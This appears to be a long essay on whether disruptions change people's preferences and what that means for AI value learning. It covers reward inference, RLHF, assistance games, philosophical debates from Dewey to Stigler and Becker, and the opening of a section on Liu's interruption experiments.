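# Preference change under disruption and what it means for value learning

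## What preferences are and how machines learn them

Preference change is a lasting difference in what a person prefers. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how often it happens. The question now matters in practice because engineers build machines that learn what people want and act on it, and most of these machines work as if preferences did not change.

Disruptions are a good place to look for preference change. A disruption is any event that stops an activity, routine or plan before the person would have stopped it, such as a phone call in the middle of a task, a train strike, an illness or an earthquake. People sometimes choose differently afterwards, but it is much harder to establish whether they also want different things.

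Suppose a violinist who practises for hours every day injures her hand. She may stop practising because it no longer leads to concerts. She may take up conducting to keep making music. Or she may find a year later that she no longer cares about music. In each case, a neighbour would at first notice only that she had stopped playing the violin.

### Wanting something for its own sake, and as a means

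The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is a disposition to rank or choose one thing over another, so a person can have a preference without acting on it. A violinist with her hand in plaster, for example, cannot choose to play but may still prefer playing to anything else. Such cases are a problem for the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. In *Preference Change* (2024), Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that cause choices. They argue that if talk of preferences only redescribed behaviour, it could not explain behaviour.

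An extrinsic preference is a preference for something as a means to, or a sign of, something else, so it depends on beliefs and on other preferences. An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli, who call these "derived" and "fundamental" preferences, give the example of two lottery tickets. A person is indifferent between them until she learns that the left-hand one has won. She then wants it very much, though her feelings about money haven't changed. They suggest that if you keep asking someone for her reasons, she will eventually say that she just likes one thing more than another. A preference she can explain only in this way is probably intrinsic.

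A change in beliefs can change what someone does even if her preferences stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the violinist values a season of concerts at 20 and practising itself at −4, and that she can't give concerts without practising. While her hand is sound, she thinks practice has a 90% chance of leading to concerts, so practising is worth 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 to her, and not practising is worth 0. After the injury she puts the chance at 10%, so practising is worth 0.1 × 20 − 4 = −2. She stops, although she still values concerts at 20. Suppose instead that her hand is fine but the value she places on concerts has fallen from 20 to 3. Practising is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 4 = −1.3, so she stops in this case too.

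A single preference can be both intrinsic and extrinsic. The violinist may love the hours with her instrument and also need them for her concerts, in which case some taste for practice will outlast her career. Information can also change an intrinsic preference without giving any reason for the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and loses the taste for company. The letter didn't show that company was a poor means to anything. So even if the violinist became indifferent to music on the day she read the surgeon's report, the change need not be in her extrinsic preferences.

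### Four explanations of a changed choice

Some changes in choice can be explained without preferences. If a violinist doesn't play because she can't hold a bow, an observer learns nothing from that about what she wants. The interesting cases are those in which she could play again, or do something close to it, and still doesn't. Her beliefs, attention or intrinsic preferences may have changed, or the difference may be noise.

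If new beliefs are responsible, her choices should follow the evidence. For example, if she thinks her hand will never be good enough, she should go back to work when she sees convincing proof that it has healed. She should also still choose music when someone describes the whole outcome, in which her hand works and the concert happens, and asks whether she wants it, because her answer then doesn't depend on her own forecasts.

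Shifted attention needs a different test. The violin is in a cupboard, her days are full of physiotherapy, and she doesn't think of playing. A reminder with no new facts should be enough to get her playing again. If she picks up the violin once somebody leaves it on the table, neither her beliefs nor her intrinsic preferences had to change.

Noise is variation in people's choices that has no consistent direction. People choose differently from one day to the next for no lasting reason, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many of their overall preferences when asked. Researchers can account for this by questioning the injured violinist repeatedly, in several wordings, and questioning uninjured violinists too. If the uninjured violinists change their minds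 as often as she does, and in the same directions, the injury doesn't explain her changes. This possibility is hard to rule out without an undisturbed comparison group.

A changed intrinsic preference is the hardest to establish, since much of the evidence for it comes from ruling out other explanations. For example, a violinist may know her hand has healed and have her violin in front of her, yet say every time that she would rather not play. Her answer also has to last, because some changes in desire are temporary. Hunger comes and goes with blood sugar, and a patient on strong painkillers may want nothing at all for a week. One positive sign is that a change in what she wants for its own sake should also affect how much she wants other routes to the same end. If she no longer cares about music, she won't want to conduct or sing either, and may leave the radio off. If she has only given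 up on her hand, conducting should appeal to her more than it did before.

Even a clear reversal between two options doesn't determine the whole new ranking. Suppose someone used to rank playing first, teaching second and gardening third, and now prefers gardening to playing. Teaching could now be first, second or third, and an observer who saw only the reversal would have to guess which.

The philosopher John Dewey thought that new desires arise when something blocks an activity. Defenders of stable tastes, such as the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, would instead attribute nearly every apparent change in preference to changes in information, prices and income.

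### From choices to a reward function

Value learning is any method by which a machine uses people's behaviour, choices or statements to infer what they want, so that it can act on it. The case for it is that nobody knows how to write the goal down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent system whose programmers tell it to cure cancer. Nothing in that instruction rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Forbidding such things one at a time doesn't help much, because the system would take the nearest route that nobody thought to forbid. Soares compares the problem to recognising cats in a video, where programmers can't write the rule by hand either and instead train a recogniser on examples.

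Training on people's choices yields a reward function, which is the numerical score that the learner assigns to outcomes to represent what a person wants. To get from choices to scores, the designer needs a rule for how wants produce choices. The usual one makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

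Here c is one of the options and P(c) is the probability that the person picks it. The reward of the option is r(c), or its expected reward when the outcome is uncertain. The sum runs over every option c′ on offer, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best. With only two options, a and b, the formula becomes

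$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[r(a) - r(b)]\big)}$$

so only the gap between the rewards matters. If a is better by 2 and β is 1, she picks it 88% of the time. If β is 3, she picks it 99.8% of the time.

Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe its advantages, including that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. But they object that people also err systematically. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities. No value of β can reproduce these systematic errors.

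This formula accommodates some explanations of the violinist's behaviour better than others. The parameter β accounts for noise. New beliefs can go into r(c) if the designer writes it as an expectation and keeps track of what the violinist believes. Attention is harder to fit in, but the designer can remove from the sum the options that didn't occur to the violinist. The formula can't represent a change in intrinsic preferences, because r doesn't depend on time.

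This is where the fixed-preference assumption comes in: the assumption that one unchanging reward function explains all of a person's behaviour and is the right thing to optimise. Given a record of choices $c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_T$, the learner searches for the r that makes the whole record most probable:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_r \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(c_t \mid r)$$

Each choice is made at a time t, but r doesn't depend on t. Suppose the violinist practised on 90 of the 100 days before her injury and on 10 of the 100 days after she recovered, and the designer has made no allowance for new beliefs. With β at 1, the learner would infer from the first hundred days alone that the reward for practising is 2.2 higher than for not practising, and from the second hundred alone that it is 2.2 lower. From all 200 days together, it infers no difference and concludes that she is indifferent to practising,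 which was not true in either period. The assumption that r is fixed also matters after learning, because the machine goes on acting on the same r for as long as it runs.

### Watching, comparing and teaching

Value learning comes in several forms, which differ mainly in what the person does. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person just lives their life. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes them as oblivious or indifferent to the learner. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for the reward function. The learner works out how someone who roughly maximised a candidate reward function would behave, compares that with what the person did, and keeps the candidates that best predict the person's behaviour.

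Behaviour alone can't separate what the violinist wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a bias towards simpler models of a person cannot exclude the hypothesis that she is trying to do as badly as possible. In the formula, flipping the signs of both β and r leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore need common sense, as well as the data, to rule out that the violinist practises every day because she hates practising. After a disruption, her wants and mistakes are even harder to tell apart, because either may have changed.

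Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the engineers fit a reward model to these judgements. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra part that outputs a single score. For a prompt x, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training minimises

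$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the two-option formula again with β set to 1, and minimising it makes the judgements that people actually gave as probable as possible. Finally, the engineers use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

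$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this expression π is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their answers are, and λ sets the price of the distance. (Lambert writes β for λ. It is not the β of the choice model.)

The recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. By 2026, Lambert reports, some developers train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one model; Nvidia used more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. RLHF is now one component of a longer process and mostly shapes style and other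 qualities that are hard to quantify. Many newer teams avoid the expense of human judges by having AI models make the comparisons. The most common reward model still uses the two-option formula.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) explain in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the reward model in RLHF learns from the pooled comparisons of many crowdworkers, so a single r has to represent all of them throughout their shifts. Lambert points out that a single worker's preferences may also shift while they label a long series of examples, although the training treats each label as independent of the last.

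Assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, give the person a more active role. She and the machine are two players with the same reward function, which only she knows. She is inclined to help the machine learn, and may get better at teaching it. The violinist might tell a digital assistant to cancel her lessons but keep her concert tickets, partly because of what this will teach it. Her instruction is far better evidence of a change in her preferences than the assistant would get by silently observing her, at least if she understands the change herself. In the standard version, however, the hidden reward function stays the same throughout the game.

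### Why designers hold preferences fixed

Assuming a fixed reward function makes the mathematics manageable. Reinforcement learning rests on the theory of Markov decision processes, which describes step-by-step choice in an environment whose rules don't change. When the reward function is also fixed, the theory provides a well-defined best solution and methods for finding it. The field developed around problems where this assumption was reasonable. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of a fixed target of 70°F. Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited the assumption of stable rewards from this earlier work, although human preferences change constantly.

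The data also give designers a reason to keep the reward function r fixed. If every moment had its own reward function, each function would have only one choice to support it, and some sequence of functions would fit any behaviour. A designer who lets r change has to specify when or how fast it changes, and can't learn this from undated comparisons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF back to rational choice theory. In that tradition, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a single utility function. The theorem is about one set of preferences, however, and does not imply that a person will have the same preferences next year.

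Researchers in the field know that preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats the assumption of fixed preferences as convenient but unrealistic. It introduces the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), a formal model in which a person's reward function can change and the machine can influence the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) still describes much of the safety literature as treating preferences as a target to infer and then optimise. How much harm this does depends on whether disruptions usually change people's beliefs or their preferences. A fixed-preference learner with a good model of beliefs can cope with a violinist who has lost faith in her hand, but it cannot represent one who has lost interest in music.

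## Philosophical arguments that interrupted activity changes what people want

Few philosophers would dispute that an injury could make a violinist lose her desire for music through its effects on her body, as a fever makes people lose their appetite. They disagree about whether an interruption can also give her a reason to want different things for their own sake, so that she learns something about what is worth wanting. John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist, made the fullest case that it can. His main opponents follow David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that people can use reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want.

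Dewey and Hume are closer than this makes them sound. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, quotes a 1930 foreword in which Dewey described his book as very nearly an essay in Hume's tradition. Both treated wanting as a natural fact about human animals, and Dewey endorsed Hume's view that a passion such as anger doesn't represent anything. They disagree about whether the facts a person learns when her plans fail can count against her ends as well as her means.

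### How a blocked habit produces a new end

Dewey thought that people are active before they desire anything, and that anyone who had watched children would know this. The economics of his day instead assumed that a person stays at rest until a desire moves her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he took the first source of conduct to be impulse, which has no aim. A hungry newborn cries without any idea that crying brings milk. When milk comes, the baby notices the connection, and later it cries in order to get fed. Only then does it have what Dewey called a desire, a tendency to act joined to an idea of the result.

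Most of daily life soon becomes habitual. Welchman describes a parent who habitually puts her daughter to bed at eight. When she sees that it is eight o'clock, she gets up and does it, and citing a desire would not explain her action any further. She may have no preference between eight and half past eight, though a neighbour who watched for a month would credit her with a firm preference for eight. If her working hours change and she settles on half past eight, she may be forming a preference for the first time, although to an observer it would look as if an old one had changed.

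Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) describes what happens when a habit fails. If a person reaches for something, guided by her eye, and her hand meets unexpected heat, she starts attending to what her hand is doing. "Only a hitch in its workings occasions emotion and provokes thought," Dewey writes of habit. He thought that desire, too, is absent while activity runs smoothly, and that it arises when an obstacle interrupts the activity, as a push to resume it. His *Theory of Valuation* (1939) extends this to judgements of value. In its central passage, quoted in Eames's *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation* (1961), Dewey argues that people evaluate only when there is "something the matter", such as a lack to make good or a conflict between tendencies.

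The blocked person then tries out courses of action in her head, which Dewey called a dramatic rehearsal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She thinks of jumping, then looks for a log to cross on, but the only one long enough is narrow at one end and she has poor balance. She also sees a hungry-looking bear on the far side, and begins to wonder whether to go to the lake at all. Whatever she settles on is her end-in-view, Dewey's term for a foreseen outcome that guides what a person does now. An attractive picture isn't enough to make an end-in-view. *Human Nature and Conduct* gives the example of flight, which remained a daydream until people studied how birds stay up despite being heavier than air.

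Finally, she acts on the new end and sees how she likes it. For Dewey, a value judgement includes a prediction that she will value the result of acting on it, and that prediction can be wrong. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman eats ice cream out of habit until she finds that it gives her stomach aches. She considers taking pills or switching to a lactose-free kind. She tries the lactose-free kind, finds it just as good, and now wants that instead, for reasons she can explain.

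Dewey thought that people search for a new end using the memory and skill supplied by habits that still work, so they do not learn more from bigger interruptions. If everything is disrupted at once, "the self goes to pieces", he wrote, and he compared the result to shell-shock. His account therefore suits a strike or a hand injury better than an earthquake in which someone loses their home, job and neighbours at once.

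### Why ends would change as well as means

Everything so far could be true of someone whose intrinsic preferences never change. The walker already wanted to avoid broken bones before she saw the ditch, and the ice-cream eater never wanted a stomach ache. Each dropped an option because they learned what it would lead to, which is how extrinsic preferences ought to behave.

Dewey's general argument against fixed ends is that every end has consequences of its own. A mariner makes for harbour in a storm, but his next activity begins there. *Human Nature and Conduct* describes ends-in-view as "turning points in activity". Welchman gives the mariner a choice of three ports. One is the safest but will delay the voyage and cost him money, another is less safe but quicker, and the third is his home port, where the crew could see their families. He can reason about which to choose because each port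 is also a means to something else. This seems right about ports, but it doesn't show that he could reason in the same way about something he wanted only for its own sake.

A better example is a man buying a suit who usually cares more about price and durability than about style, but needs this suit for job interviews. Dewey argues that the man must decide how much weight to give style while he looks at the suits. He can't just add up fixed weights for each quality, because he has no weight for style that already covers this case. A Humean would answer that the man wants the job and that style has become a means to it. The change that matters would come later, if he gets the job and finds that he likes good tailoring even when no one is interviewing him. Dewey believed that this happens all the time, and that appraising something as a means alters how much a person prizes it as an end. This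 is a claim about human psychology, so conceptual argument alone won't settle it.

An activity can also give people ends they didn't have when they began it. According to Dewey, people threw and shot before there were targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. Someone who takes up archery for the exercise may care a year later about how tightly her arrows group, although none of her earlier ends implied it. If an injury then rules out archery, she may come to care in the same way about whatever she does instead.

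Dewey can still accept that people value some things for themselves. McDonald argues in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that Dewey refined the idea of intrinsic value rather than abandoning it. Dewey counted enjoyments as valuable in themselves, but he also asked what else they bring. Sweets, for example, are nice to eat but bad for the teeth. Welchman adds that, for Dewey, whether someone values a thing for itself depends on how she sees it in a given situation, which can change. Dewey can therefore distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic preferences, as long as nobody treats the list of intrinsic ones as permanent.

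### Experience as evidence about what to want

Dewey never made it clear how liking something could be evidence that it is worth wanting. Eames found that in some passages liking "passes insensibly" into judgement, while in others a definite shock comes between them. In 1949 Dewey conceded that he had separated the two too sharply and called the difference one of emphasis. Eames thought that this only replaced one problem with another. If liking and judging differ in kind, Dewey has to explain how a judgement bears on a liking. If they differ only in degree, all valuing may reduce to feeling, or all of it to thought.

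Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) offers an answer. In practical induction, a person draws a general conclusion about what to want from experiences of particular things as good or bad, much as people ordinarily draw a general belief from observed cases. Pleasure and displeasure play the role of observations. Suppose the violinist, stuck at home, agrees to teach a neighbour's child. She enjoys the first lesson immensely, and then a lesson with a second pupil just as much. She concludes that teaching is worth doing and looks for more pupils. She could be wrong, because her delight may only have been due to novelty, but she would probably find out after another twenty lessons.

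Millgram argues that people need to be able to reason like this because they keep running into situations that their existing ends don't cover, or cover badly. Someone who could reason only from those ends would then have no basis for deciding what to do. He also says that people can't start wanting something just because wanting it would be convenient. The injured violinist might be happier if she longed to be an accountant, but that gives her no reason to think accountancy is worth wanting. Likewise, nobody can come to believe that the sun is out just because believing it would be pleasant. Millgram takes this similarity as a sign that desires, like beliefs, depend on evidence.

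An instrumentalist, who thinks that all practical reasoning is about means, will say that the violinist wanted delight all along and has only found a new source of it. Millgram answers that pleasure is a sign of what is worth wanting and need not be the thing wanted. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine suggests a rough test, which is to offer her a machine that would produce the delight of teaching without any pupils. If she turns it down, she wants more than delight. Even then, a Humean could say that she always wanted to be useful to somebody.

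Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) relies less on new experience. On his account, people deliberate about final ends, the things they want for their own sake, largely by making them more specific. For twenty years the violinist's wish to make music has meant playing in an orchestra, and she has rarely had to distinguish the two. After the injury she has to specify the wish again, perhaps as conducting or singing in a choir. Conducting is a way of making music, not a means to it as a bus is a means to reaching the hall.

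Richardson judges a specification by its coherence, meaning how well a person's ends support and make sense of one another. If the violinist also wants, for its own sake, to be at home when her children are, then teaching in the afternoons fits her ends better than evening concerts did. That is a reason to teach which doesn't turn either end into a means to the other. The example also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a preference has changed. Her intrinsic preference survived the injury if she wanted music, but not if she wanted orchestral playing, and she may never have had occasion to decide which she wanted.

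### Changes that nobody chose

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that can both teach a person something she could not have learned without having them and alter her core preferences. Becoming a parent is Paul's best-known example. Paul asks how anyone could rationally choose such an experience by estimating how much she will value the result, when she can't know what it will be like or what she will care about by then. Paul suggests that a person might instead choose based on whether she wants to find out who she would become.

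A violinist who has just injured her hand in a car door has no such choice to make. But Paul's point about knowledge still applies to her, and it undermines a natural test of whether her preferences changed or she only became better informed. The test would be to ask what she would have chosen before the accident if she had known everything she knows now. If part of what she knows now comes only from living through a year without playing, nobody could have told her earlier self. Fully informing that earlier self would require putting her through the year, which might change what she wanted.

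Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), objects to picturing such changes as leaps, because people often come to hold a value gradually, over years. In her example, a student takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has something she can't yet hear. The student doesn't fully value the music, or she wouldn't need the class, but she isn't there only for the credit. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that she acts on a value she only partly grasps and expects to understand better later. This is a problem for Hume's followers, because the goal that explains her effort isn't yet among her desires. They can reply that she already wants to become someone who appreciates music. Callard thinks this misdescribes what the student is doing, since she can't yet say what appreciating it would involve.

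By Callard's standard, an unchosen event can't by itself make someone an aspirant. If the violinist wakes up in hospital indifferent to music, she has not learned or achieved anything. But if she joins a choir because she suspects singing could come to matter to her, though she doesn't enjoy it yet, the injury gave her the occasion to aspire and she is doing the work herself. Someone who met her a year later might find her equally uninterested in the violin in either case.

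### The Humean reply

Hume's argument starts from the premise that reasoning establishes facts and the connections between them. A man who learns that the fruit he wants doesn't taste as he supposed, or that his plan won't work, will stop wanting it, because his want rested on a belief. Wanting to be out of pain doesn't seem to rest on any belief. It doesn't represent the world, so no fact can show it to be mistaken. Experience may still remove or replace it, but only as a cause, in the way the letter made the bereaved person lose her taste for company.

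A modern Humean can accept much more of Dewey's view than this. Bernard Williams, in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), counted imagination as part of deliberation, so vividly picturing an outcome can create or end a desire. He required only that deliberation start from something in the person's existing motivations, and most of Dewey's examples easily meet that requirement.

Dewey also made concessions that help the other side. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he agreed that judgement eventually comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear". *Educational Values*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916), goes further, saying that intrinsic values "are not objects of judgment". His defence is that a liking someone takes for granted on one occasion may come into question on another. The man in the suit shop doesn't ask whether he wants a better-paid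 job, but a year in the job might make him ask. The Humean then asks on what grounds he would stop wanting it. If the job makes him miserable, he stops wanting it because he still wishes not to be miserable, as he did before he took the job.

The disputed step is the claim that some deeper end always stays fixed through the revision. A Humean can always name one. Dewey distrusted such explanations. He complained that theorists of self-love notice that every act satisfies the person in some way, and then treat satisfaction as the motive for every act. "She always wanted fulfilment" fits a violinist who goes back to the orchestra, one who teaches, and one who opens a bakery, so no one could have used it to predict what she would do. More specific claims can be checked. If she happily spent her rehearsal breaks coaching the younger players for twenty years, that is evidence that she always liked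 helping people to play better, and the Humean explanation is then the better one.

### Stable tastes and changing skills

Stigler and Becker went further than Hume, who had no trouble with ends that change for no reason. In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977) they proposed to explain behaviour on the assumption that tastes hardly change or differ between people at all. In their model people don't want goods or activities as such. They use goods, time and skill to produce what they do want, such as health or the enjoyment of music. In simplified form:

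$$U = U(M_t, Z_t), \qquad M_t = f(h_t, S_t)$$

Here U is the person's utility, $M_t$ is her enjoyment of music at time t, and $Z_t$ is everything else she enjoys. She produces $M_t$ from hours of music, $h_t$, and a stock of skill and knowledge, $S_t$, which grows with past exposure. U stays the same throughout her life, but $S_t$ changes, and with it the number of hours she needs for each unit of enjoyment.

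A loss of skill can change what people do even if their tastes stay the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Before her injury, the violinist gets 4 units of enjoyment from an hour of playing and 2 from an hour of gardening, so she plays. After a year away her fingers are stiff and an hour of playing yields only 1 unit, so she gardens instead. Each hour of practice would raise the yield by 0.01. For the first hundred hours she would enjoy playing less than gardening, losing 50 units in total, and she would need another hundred hours to make up the loss. A thirty-year-old would probably go back to playing. A violinist who expected to retire within 200 hours of playing would keep gardening, and her friends would say that she had lost interest in music, even though her tastes hadn't changed.

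Stigler and Becker also explained habit by the time and information it takes to make a new decision. Because of these demands, it makes sense to keep a habit through a brief disturbance and to look for something better when the change seems likely to last. A long disruption could therefore change behaviour permanently where a short one would not, without changing tastes.

The obvious objection is that nobody can observe the price of a unit of enjoyment, so unless someone measures skill separately, an economist can attribute any change in behaviour to a hidden change in that price. Stigler and Becker admitted that they could not prove their thesis and defended it as a research strategy, arguing that "her tastes changed" is too easy an explanation for whatever someone does. Their complaint is fair, but people can invent hidden changes in skill just as easily.

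The model also treats playing the violin as a means. The violinist would say that she plays for the sake of playing, while Stigler and Becker would say that she plays to produce enjoyment, and Dewey disagrees with them on this point. Becker's later book *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) reduces the disagreement. It keeps an overall utility function fixed but lets a person's preferences over ordinary goods and activities change with her accumulated experience. Both sides can then agree that she used to rank playing above gardening and no longer does. They still disagree about what would lead her to take up the violin again. If the only problem is lost skill, she should return to playing once she regains it.

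### Can anyone learn a final value?

The last argument is more abstract and applies to any mind, human or machine. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, traces it to Aristotle and Hume. If cosmic rays or a dull hammer rearranged someone's brain for the better, that would not count as learning, because learning means adjusting in response to feedback. Feedback measures how far things are from how they should be, so it presupposes a goal. Anything that learns a supposedly final goal must therefore be adjusting it against some further standard. But then that standard was the real final goal, and the goal it adjusted was only a means.

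Petersen's example of ordinary learning is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen above its knights only because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game. Its preference for winning did not come from the games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the same is true of reinforcement learning in general, where a system improves its estimates of what leads to reward while its reward function stays the same. He also describes a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values are written in a sealed envelope. The machine could study the person who wrote them and revise its guesses for years, but Bostrom says, "Learning does not change the goal," only the machine's beliefs about it.

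People might be like this. Perhaps the violinist has always wanted whatever would suit her, and each interruption helps her learn what that is. On this view, her apparently new intrinsic preference is a new belief about what suits her.

Richardson would deny one step of the argument, that whatever corrects an end must be a more final end. When the violinist's love of music conflicts with her love of her children, she may revise either in light of the other, and neither has to be the standard for both. People revise beliefs the same way, without one supreme belief that tests the others. A defender of the argument could say that coherence is then the real final goal. But coherence isn't what the violinist spends her time pursuing, or what she would miss if she gave up music.

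Millgram would reject an earlier step in Petersen's argument, the claim that final goals carry no information that experience could confirm or refute. If delight and boredom are evidence about what is worth wanting, experience can correct wants as it corrects beliefs. Petersen could reply that boredom is an error signal and that freedom from boredom is the underlying goal. This would save the argument, but every mechanism that corrects a person's course would then count as one of her final goals, whether or not she cares about it. We would then learn much less about what people want from the conclusion that final goals never change.

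Dewey's position is the most open to objection of the three. Someone who tests every new end by whether it gets activity going again seems to have a fixed final goal of getting activity going again. Dewey would probably answer that this goal has no content until a particular problem gives it some. A ditch and a broken hand call for different responses, and nothing settled beforehand what would count as a good way to go on from either. This conflicts with Bostrom's picture, in which the envelope has something written in it before anyone starts guessing. If no fact about the violinist before her injury determined what would suit her after it, she had no existing answer to discover, and partly created one by living through the year. Petersen sketches another reply, in which a complex final value that a system can learn is a blend of many simpler ones.

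### The violinist after her recovery

Suppose the violinist teaches during the year of her injury. Her hand then heals completely and the orchestra offers her seat back, but she declines and goes on teaching.

Stigler and Becker would first consider whether she has lost her technique. If she has, they can explain her choice by that loss, and six months of paid retraining ought to bring her back. If she retrains, plays as well as ever, and still prefers teaching her pupils, they could point to the teaching skill she has built up. That explanation is weaker, because the skill she gained in one year would have to outweigh two decades on the violin.

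A Humean would search the musician's past for a desire that teaching satisfies. Her coaching during rehearsal breaks would be good evidence of one. If no such desire turns up, and she used to find children tedious, the Humean can still consistently say that the year caused her to want something new. She could also have settled for teaching because she couldn't play, a case of sour grapes, but then the offer of her old seat should have tempted her.

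Dewey and Millgram would ask how she came to prefer teaching. If she took it up when her routine broke down, noticed what she liked about it, tried it with different pupils and continued because it kept going well, they would say she had learned what to want. If she drifted into it and has never thought about it, neither has grounds to call the change an improvement, although her preference may be just as strong.

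These accounts may give the same predictions about everything she will do from now on but different interpretations of her past. If she would always have preferred teaching had she known what it was like, her twenty years in the orchestra are poor evidence of what she really wanted, even at the time. If the year changed her preferences, her time in the orchestra is good evidence of what she wanted then, but not of what she wants now.

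## Laboratory experiments on interrupted decisions and tasks

It is hard to learn from the violinist's year away from music because nobody can know what she would have wanted if she had never hurt her hand. Experimenters avoid this problem by interrupting a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves. But they can only interrupt people in small ways, usually for between a few seconds and a few minutes, and they record what people choose straight afterwards. Such an experiment can establish that an interruption altered a choice, but not that it changed a preference in the full sense, because nobody checks whether the difference lasts.

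### Four experiments on interrupted choices

Liu (2008), in *Focusing on Desirability*, tested whether interrupting and then resuming a decision changes what people choose. In the first study, 128 adults recruited online imagined choosing between two parks for a weekend hike. One had waterfalls and creeks but was 70 miles away and had little parking. The other had boulders and bushes, was 40 miles away and had plenty of parking.

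Half of the participants read the descriptions, were asked which park they would choose, and were then unexpectedly told to stop thinking about it and switch tasks. They counted backwards in sevens from 175 to 105, typing each number, then returned to the same descriptions and chose. The others did the counting before they saw the parks, so both groups had done the same work by the time they chose. The waterfalls were chosen by 84% of the interrupted participants and 65% of the uninterrupted ones (p = 0.01; if interruptions made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments).

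Liu timed the participants to check whether the interrupted ones had thought for longer. Interrupted participants spent 32 seconds on the decision, 22 before the counting and 10 after it, while uninterrupted participants spent 28. The difference was not statistically significant, and the time people spent did not predict which park they chose.

Liu's own explanation distinguishes desirability, which is how good an outcome would be, from feasibility, which is how cheap, easy or likely it is. Earlier experiments had suggested that people treat desirability as the point of an action and feasibility as a detail. For example, they think about how much they like a band when the concert is months away, and about the ticket price when it is this week. Liu proposed that someone who meets a choice for the first time considers all the information given, including the mileage and the parking. When she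 returns to the choice, the details are no longer new, so she doesn't go through them again and focuses mostly on her main goal.

Participants' answers to a questionnaire fitted this account. Interrupted participants reported paying less attention to accessibility than the others (3.98 against 4.53, p = 0.05) and about as much to scenery. When Liu controlled for attention to accessibility, the interruption no longer significantly predicted choice. But people answered the questions after choosing, which weakens this evidence. Someone who has just picked the distant park may conclude that she can't have cared much about parking.

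Study 2 extended the idea to risk. Ninety-nine Stanford students chose between a 70% chance of $40 and a 40% chance of $120, and later between a printer with slightly better print and one that was slightly more reliable. Liu interrupted each student during one of the two decisions. The text appeared line by line so that everyone had the same time to read it and nobody could anticipate the interruption, as some participants in Study 1 might have. Among interrupted students, 71% chose the riskier gamble, compared with 48% of those who weren't interrupted, and 53% chose the printer with better print, compared with 32% (p = 0.04 for both).

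A separate group of 35 people had rated the chance of winning as more important than the amount, and reliability as more important than print quality. If the interruption had only made students focus on what mattered most to them, it should have pushed them towards the safer gamble and the reliable printer. The riskier gamble was worth $48 on average and the safer one only $28, so the interrupted students had higher expected winnings. The uninterrupted choice may not always reflect what people want.

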